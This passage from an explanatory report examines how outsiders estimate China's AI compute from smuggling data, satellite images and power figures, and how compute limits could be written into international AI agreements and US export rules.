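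Other published estimates are a weaker check than they seem. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it also built on CNAS's work. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That figure counts chips, so the comparable Epoch AI estimate is 466,000 chips. Epoch AI's median is higher, at about 660,000, because it is in H100-equivalents and many of the chips are Blackwells.

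Some evidence suggests a higher total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents and trade data from a six-month window, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1,000 watts per chip, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s if all the chips were B200s. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since they published in December 2026 and found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in that year alone. They reserve much of their data for paying subscribers, so the 1.5-gigawatt figure is hard for anyone else to check.

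### Do the two Chinese totals count the same chips?

Adding these pieces together gives an outside estimate of China's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged cases as about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two sources.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
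|---|---|
| Huawei, 2024–25 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia H20s, sold legally | 220,000 |
| Other legal chips, by subtraction | about 270,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Total | about 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) |

China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each, but the H20 row is small because each chip has only 15% of an H100's peak speed. The customs data supports a similar total, since 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide is 2 million. But that estimate also comes from Epoch AI and probably uses much of the same information about Huawei, so it is only partly independent.

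China's official total for the same date was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at dense FP16. That is roughly 13% below the central outside estimate and well inside its range, so the size of the official figure is plausible. A twofold error, for example from quoting every chip's speed with sparsity, would be hard to reconcile with the outside evidence.

The two totals can agree in size while covering different chips. The outside estimate includes smuggled chips, which operators have good reason not to report. It leaves out Chinese chip designers other than Huawei, and its estimates for Huawei go back only to 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. It also counts chips on delivery, while the official figure should cover only working equipment. This table shows that very different combinations can produce the official total. The table assumes that operators had not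 yet installed 15% of the delivered chips.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Official total includes smuggled chips | Official total excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0 |
| Not yet installed | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Chips missing from the outside estimate | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Official total | 1.61 | 1.61 |

CAICT cited an estimate that China bought 2.7 million chips in 2024, which gives some idea of which column is closer. The outside sources account for about 1.6 million of them: 450,000 from Huawei, about a million H20s and some 170,000 smuggled chips. The other 1.1 million would add between 160,000 and 360,000 H100-equivalents if each chip's speed fell between that of an H20 and a Huawei 910B. The left column could include almost none of them. If the smuggling median is about right, the official total probably misses a large share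 of the smuggled chips or some other large group, such as internet companies' private clusters.

Growth during 2025 is another reason to doubt that the totals match chip for chip. The outside sources add about 1.07 million H100-equivalents in that year, so their total at the end of 2024 was about 0.8 million. By June 2025 it would have been 1.3 million if half of the additions had arrived, or nearly 1.1 million if only a quarter had. The official figure for June was 0.8 million. The outside estimate was therefore between a third and two-thirds higher than the official one in June, but only about 16% higher in December. The gap should not have closed so quickly if both had always covered the same chips. This supports the suspicion, already raised by the official jump in late 2025, that the ministry had begun counting sites it previously missed. A backlog of delivered chips could also have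 contributed, but measuring its effect would require a breakdown by chip model and site.

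## Checking a figure against buildings, power and satellite images

Researchers can also check a compute figure by looking for the data centers. Large numbers of working chips need a building, a power supply and cooling, and outsiders can often see all three. If researchers can estimate how much power a building supplies to its computers, they can work out how many chips it could run.

### Estimating a site's power

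Epoch AI publishes an open database of such estimates called AI Data Centers, which began in 2025 as Frontier Data Centers. According to its *Methodology*, the search for a data center usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or an earlier database. If the reports name only a county, the researchers look for freshly cleared land in free, low-resolution satellite images. They found a group of Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

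Sharper commercial images then show whether a building is likely to be an AI data center. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, but they rarely have the same combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

Permits can add details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Permits also describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so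 this is not an outside endorsement.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans are a good guide to how much heat it can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

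"IT power" is the power available to servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lights.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total site power, which Epoch AI assumes is at most about 1.2 times the IT power at a Google site. If Google installed no spare towers, the building's IT power would therefore be between 175 and 210 MW.

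Most estimates are less accurate than this. Depending on how the operator runs it, a cooling unit can remove as little as half or as much as twice the heat the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of these cases, so it may do worse at new sites. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that would mean an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

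Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers can lead to underestimates, because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

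Combining several kinds of evidence is much safer than relying on one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Turning megawatts into chips

The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by all other computing and networking equipment in the building. Epoch AI distinguishes four levels of power use, each including the one before: the chips, the servers, all IT equipment, and the whole facility. The rough figure of 1,000 watts per chip used earlier is too low for the newest chips once the other IT equipment is included.

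SpaceX has published unusually good data on power use per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that a SpaceX filing for investors gave both chip counts and power for the Colossus 2 data center. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW, or about 1,900 watts per chip. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as covering only the servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which makes about 2,170 watts per chip.

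The power figure also indicates that SpaceX counted individual GPUs. "GB200" strictly refers to a superchip with two GPUs, so 110,000 of them could mean 220,000 GPUs. But a 72-GPU rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 1,800 watts per GPU and 3,600 per superchip, and SpaceX's 1,900 watts per unit is close to the figure for a single GPU.

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its compute over time as electrical power. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its estimated compute grew 17-fold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

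The table shows what 1.9 GW would support if OpenAI had used only one kind of chip. The A100 and H100 rows multiply the chip's rated power (400 and 700 watts) by 1.74, a ratio Epoch AI uses when it lacks details of the server. The last column assumes that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads, and that the whole site needs 1.3 times its IT power.

| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents if 1.9 GW is IT power | H100-equivalents if 1.9 GW is the whole site |
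|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 700 watts | 0.86 million | 0.66 million |
| H100 | 1,220 watts | 1.56 million | 1.20 million |
| GB200, counted as single GPUs | 2,170 watts | 2.21 million | 1.70 million |

The choice between H100s and GB200s changes the result by about 40%, and the meaning of "1.9 GW" changes it by another 30%. Epoch AI's 90% range, from 1.25 to 2.19 million, is almost as wide as the gap between the lowest H100 figure and the highest GB200 figure.

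The central estimate looks reasonable, though. If all the 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 went to GB200s, these and the 386,000 H100-equivalents from the year before would total 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That treats the 1.3 GW as IT power. If it covers the whole site, the total would be 1.55 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million is about halfway between the two.

When a building's owner discloses nothing, Epoch AI infers the chips from what the company was buying shortly before the building opened. A ranking by power can therefore differ from a ranking by compute. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ranks first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. However, Colossus 2 has the most compute of any known site.

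### Huawei's data center in Horinger

The most detailed public example of this method in China is a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2.

The site has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers, which produce much less heat than AI servers. The remaining four buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South, have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT equipment.

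The researchers looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored "ghosts," which indicate moving blades. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, dates the opening of the first building to June 2025 and the next two to May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December, three months after local officials announced that they had processed its completion paperwork.

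The three working buildings have 170 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's data, and the fourth will bring the total to 216 MW. That is 76% of the 286 MW that the cooling could support, because Epoch AI scales down each building's capacity based on a local report that about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area were in use. The correction is sensible, since empty racks hold no chips, but it makes the result depend partly on Chinese reporting. The 76% rate also covers the whole area, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbors. With every rack full, the three working buildings would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

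Cottier and Bye also inferred how many chips of each type the site holds. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had made four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They checked this against Huawei's estimated sales and found that the site would have taken 11% of all the 910Cs made by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's largest data centers. Their 90% range for the site's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

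By power, the gap is much smaller:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |

Huawei's chips do less than half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's GB200s for the same power. If Horinger contained GB200s instead, it would have almost 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the buildings could look the same from above. This is unlikely at Horinger, because Huawei owns the chips there and its documents mention its own AI servers. It is more plausible for a Chinese operator that doesn't make its own chips, because many of the chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into China are Blackwells, like the GB200.

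Researchers can use satellite images to put an upper limit on a site's compute if they have estimated its power correctly and know the most efficient chip the owner could have obtained. The images can't show which chips are inside, whether they are training a model or serving customers, or who is renting them.

Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents come to 80 EFLOPS at dense FP16, or about 3% of the 2,592 EFLOPS that China's industry ministry reported as the national total for September 2026. Epoch AI's figure for the site, 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, is for 8-bit arithmetic, so comparing it with the ministry's total would overstate the share at 6%.

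After a broad search of China's main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They are the data center company VNET's site in Ulanqab and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Together, the three sites would supply about a tenth of the official total. The rest would take almost 30 more sites nearly as big as Horinger, or many more small ones. The ministry had counted 52 clusters of at least 10,000 chips by June, so a total of this size is possible, but nobody has published images that account for most of it.

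### How much of the world's compute the databases cover

Epoch AI's older database, GPU Clusters, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues put its coverage at about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever made, and about 15% of what the largest companies owned. It covered well-known systems better, including about half of those that developers had used for the 25 largest training runs.

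The newer database had a similar share at first, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put at 15% of the "20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide." Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how well the rules of an international AI agreement could be enforced.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The Chinese share is even clearer evidence, because Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the chips to China, and a count of physical chips there would be at least twice as high. You and colleagues estimate that Huawei made about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip ownership data assigns all Huawei chips to Chinese customers.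 China also bought around 1.5 million H20s.

Fifteen percent of the total is therefore about 3 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from the same data that "on the order of a million chips" have no traceable owner, and that no hidden cluster could be much larger than that. The unit matters here too, because a million H100-equivalents is only about 400,000 Blackwell chips.

Coverage has since risen a lot. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the database covered 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much compute the world has or how much of it is running.

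The missing half probably differs from the half that Epoch AI has found. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and many sites under 100 MW are too obscure to appear in the news. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance the list. So adding up a country's listed sites gives only a minimum for that country, and dividing that sum by the database's total gives an unreliable estimate of its share of the world total.

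Estimates for working sites are also more reliable than forecasts. When it launched the database, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By August 2026 its estimate was 1.11 million, and it expected the next building to open in February 2027.

### The size below which sites are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, which they treat as equal to 10,000 H100s. Their evidence is a test of an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

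Four sites are too few to show how often such a search would miss small data centers. A search that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect result for larger sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were 20, the true success rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, compared with 97% if there were 100. They warn that the 10 MW line comes from a single study and doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

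Still, there is a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW: smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as other buildings.

| Size of site | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
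| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

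Searching for smaller data centers also means checking more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Deliberate concealment makes detection less likely at every size.

Electricity records could help with smaller sites. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power steadily, so the records can only produce a list of possible data centers. The US Energy Information Administration's proposed survey would cover sites as small as a tenth of the satellite limit. According to Voltgrid News, the agency wants to replace estimates of data centers' electricity use with data from individual facilities, though outsiders would see only totals.

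The amount of compute that fits under 10 MW depends on the chip. It is about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and about 11,600 with GB200s. A hundred sites of that size filled with GB200s would have almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of China's official total, and a satellite search might miss all of them. As chips become more efficient, sites with the same power capacity will hold more compute.

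For countries with less compute, the limit can rule out this kind of check. India's 38,231 GPUs come from 14 providers, an average of about 2,700 each. If those were H100s at a single site, they would need a little over 3 MW, which is under the limit. Some providers surely have more, and many probably keep their GPUs in big shared data centers, where the cooling also serves ordinary servers. The images would not show how many GPUs India has in either case. Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, is also under the limit at about 6 MW, although its operators publish the number of chips.

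## Writing a compute limit into an international agreement

A 10% error in a national compute figure does little harm in a ministry's growth chart, but it matters much more once governments have promised one another to stay below a limit. Researchers have drafted agreements with such limits. Anyone drafting an agreement like this has to decide what to limit, which unit to use, where to set the limit, and who may change it later.

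*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is an unusually detailed draft from MIRI, the source of one of the H100-equivalent definitions above. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. The agreement would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and it would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Both limits are best guesses that negotiators could change.

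### What to limit

A limit on the operations in one training run comes closest to addressing people's worries, since models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. It also leaves owners free to use their chips for other work. But nobody can see the number of operations from outside a building, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The agreement also needs to define "training" carefully. Scher and colleagues include later adjustments to a finished model, and they set a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and a treaty cannot recall the ones that people have already downloaded.

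A limit on the speed of a cluster is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they run. It also restricts training indirectly, because a small cluster takes a long time to complete a large run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval for any run above 10^22 operations and bans runs above 10^24. They calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore still train small models.

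The hard part is deciding where a cluster ends. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. If an owner spread chips across many buildings joined by slow links, the chips would meet only the last of these criteria, and inspectors would have to know about the job to notice.

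A cap on all the chips in a country is the simplest limit to state. It limits inference as well as training, and it limits what a government could do in the first months after leaving the agreement. But it works only if the national total is correct, and it treats chips in a hospital the same as chips in a weapons laboratory. Instead of a national cap, Scher and colleagues would let the coalition limit annual production of AI chips, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

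Power is the easiest quantity to observe from outside, but a limit in megawatts would be unequal and would weaken with time. Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's, so China would get less than half as much compute as the United States from the same limit. Each new generation of chips would also raise the amount of compute the limit allows. Power is therefore more useful for checking a declaration than for setting the limit.

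### Choosing the unit

The number 15,824 has two meanings in the MIRI draft. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 TFLOP/s times 16 bits) and also the speed of sixteen H100s in TFLOP/s (16 chips times 989). The two figures match only because the bit length and the number of chips both happen to be 16.

The correct limit for a cluster is 253,184 TPP. An official who copied 15,824 into a regulation as the TPP limit would allow only one H100, and one who wrote 253,184 TFLOP/s would allow 256. A treaty could avoid these errors by making one unit binding and giving the others only as labeled examples.

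The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 GB, the total for sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues added this limit to prevent people from splitting a large training run among small clusters. It also closes a gap for chips with slow arithmetic and a lot of memory:

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Most chips under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |
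| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |

Without the memory rule, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside the monitoring system. Those chips would be very good at running finished models.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would spare nearly all hobbyists. It would still cover many small organizations. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, but a single server with eight B200s exceeds it, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

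For training runs, the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation would normally count as two, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so developers cannot lower their count by using lower precision. TPP does give lower-precision operations less weight, so the two rules are not fully consistent. Four B300s stay under both cluster limits, but at half their peak 4-bit speed they would reach 10^24 operations in about 14 months, compared with two years for the sixteen H100s.

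### How high to set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe enforcement in detail and found that only four set numerical limits. These are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts their cluster limits from operations per second into H100s at dense FP16.

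| Proposal | Clusters needing a license or monitoring | In H100s | Banned clusters | In H100s | Banned training runs (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | None | | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | | None | | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | 101 | 10^19 | 10,100 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,010 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^27 |

The limits of 10^17 and above would allow only half as many H100s at FP8 as at 16-bit precision. A treaty would therefore have to state the precision, which the US reporting rule proposed in 2024 did not do.

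The training limits differ by a factor of 1,000. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, while performing 10^27 in the same time would take a million H100s.

Aguirre would ban the same training runs as Miotti and colleagues but allow much larger clusters. At full speed, Aguirre's largest legal cluster would reach the training limit of 10^27 operations in 116 days, so preventing violations depends mainly on the training ban, and someone has to monitor what the cluster runs. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow would need more than three years at full speed, or about eight years at 40% of peak. Their cluster limit would therefore stop most violations by itself, but it would also forbid large data centers that serve finished models.

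Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Their limit is below what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its V3 model (3 × 10^24 operations). Earlier arms control agreements also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its parties scrap dozens of large warships.

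The argument for a higher limit is mainly about enforcement. Satellites can reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, which is about 600 times a limit of 16. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police. A limit of 10,000 H100s would be far easier to enforce, but it would let a government keep many clusters of 9,000. If developers could train across those clusters, they could do everything the treaty was meant to prevent.

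### The American caps on chips by country

Unlike these researchers, the US government has published national caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, could get advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under the strict existing rules. Every other country got an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

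The allowance would cover about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 per chip, but only about 22,000 B200s. A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice as much. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the wider aim as making sure that the world's AI "runs on American rails."

However, 50,000 H100s was not a ceiling on what a country could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that only chips sold under ordinary licenses counted against the allowance. Small orders needed no license, and companies that passed a security review had allowances of their own:

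| Buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts against the country's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| One buyer of small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | No |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | No |

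Three approved companies in one country could therefore have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the country's 50,000. American and allied companies could apply for another kind of approval, which let them put up to 7% of their worldwide AI compute in any one middle-group country. The country allowance mainly limited buyers that the United States hadn't approved, and was partly meant to push them to apply.

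The total also depends on how old chips are counted. Under its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have subtracted chips that failed, disappeared or left the country through resale. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The American method is more accurate if owners are honest, but the MIRI method is safer in a treaty because it keeps a government from making room for new chips by falsely reporting old ones as lost.

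Applying even this allowance would have required better statistics than many countries have. India was in the middle group, and the chips in its public rental pool are equivalent to anywhere from 21,000 to 70,000 H100s. If they had all come under ordinary licenses after the caps began, India would have used between 42% and 140% of its allowance.

SIA (2025), the US semiconductor trade association, told the government that the AI diffusion rule was poorly calibrated, ignored accurate data and imposed quotas on many mainstream products. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

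No company had to comply with the caps. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that officials had orders not to enforce it, and that the department promised a formal notice and a replacement. The online record for Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still listed the rescission as an agenda item. The caps are therefore an example of how to draft national limits, but they provide no evidence about whether such limits can be enforced.

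The United States has since dealt with some countries individually. If the 100,000 chips a year reportedly allowed for Stargate UAE are all B200s, the Emirates will get about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than four times what the Diffusion Rule allowed ordinary buyers over three years.

### Chips designed to fit a rule

The choice of unit also affects which chips companies make. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting the rate from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

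A year later the government dropped the link speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This kept companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The restrictions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in 2025, cover chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density is at least 3.2. Nvidia reduced the computing performance of its H20 to a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so the chip just avoids both restrictions. It kept the H20's memory fast because neither test measured memory.

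Each redesign complied with the law by reducing only what the law measured. A treaty would give chipmakers and governments the same incentive. Limiting several quantities at once, as the MIRI draft does with speed and memory, leaves less room for such redesigns but makes the rule harder to apply to unusual chips.

In January 2026 American officials based limits on existing products instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of chip exports to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, so the exporter's datasheet isn't enough.

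A related US tariff of 25% uses even narrower ranges. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, if their memory bandwidth is also within a narrow range. These ranges are meant to cover the same two products. A new chip with a TPP of 18,000 would escape the tariff. Limits this narrow can work for a tariff that officials revise often but would be a poor choice for a treaty that takes years to amend.

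### Changing the limit later

A limit's purpose determines whether it should rise or fall over time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose a "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. The paper cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act allows updates to the threshold but has no formula for them.

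A compute limit meant to hold back AI capabilities has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better training methods. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations would match one of today's 10^24 runs, and sixteen unmonitored H100s could finish it in a week. To control capabilities equally well, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when it would apply to ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and probably impractical, so they would also ban much research on better training methods.

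The same estimate helps explain why the proposals differ so widely. The thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 corresponds to a little more than six years of progress in methods.

The MIRI draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs the approval of a council that begins with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This is quick enough for an emergency, but it has a serious weakness over the longer term. Better methods make a fixed limit more permissive every year, and either government can keep the old limit by refusing to agree to a new one. An agreement could instead lower the limit automatically on a published schedule and require both governments' consent to halt the reductions.

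Some rules set the limit as a share instead of a fixed number. Under the 2026 export policy, total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. Such a limit needs no revision as chips improve, but it controls only the ratio between two countries. Both countries' totals could still grow indefinitely, so it suits a competition better than an agreement to halt growth.

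*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey includes conditions that would void the whole treaty. They mostly set out how one country can leave. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organization would work out when it is safe to raise the limit. A fixed end date alone would encourage developers to prepare for that date, for instance by building up facilities.

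Finke also recommends that a departing country give four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for the largest permitted training run and is starting to build a data center for them. Building one has taken about four months at the fastest so far, so a longer notice period could let the outsider catch up before the members were free to respond. But short notice also helps a member that has secretly prepared to leave, since the others would have only four months to react.

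### How accurate the count has to be

China's two official totals for the end of June 2026 differ by 215 EFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares this gap with the proposed limits. The last column shows how accurate China's national total would have to be for one extra cluster the size of each limit to be detectable.

| Limit | In H100s | Clusters of that size in the gap | Accuracy needed |
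|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | About 13,600 | 0.0007% |
| 10^17 operations per second | 101 | 2,150 | 0.005% |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | 215 | 0.05% |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 21 | 0.5% |
| AI Diffusion Rule's country allowance | 50,000 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 2 | 4.6% |

The two Chinese figures differ by about 10%, so even the most permissive limit would require figures twice as accurate. If the chips that account for the difference worked together at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in a little over three hours and 10^27 in about four and a half months.

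Both numbers come from Chinese officials and probably differ in coverage, so the gap of 217,000 H100-equivalents does not suggest that China is hiding chips. But the gap does show that nobody can enforce a limit on clusters by watching a national total. Inspectors would need a list of sites and chips, and a way to find sites missing from the list.

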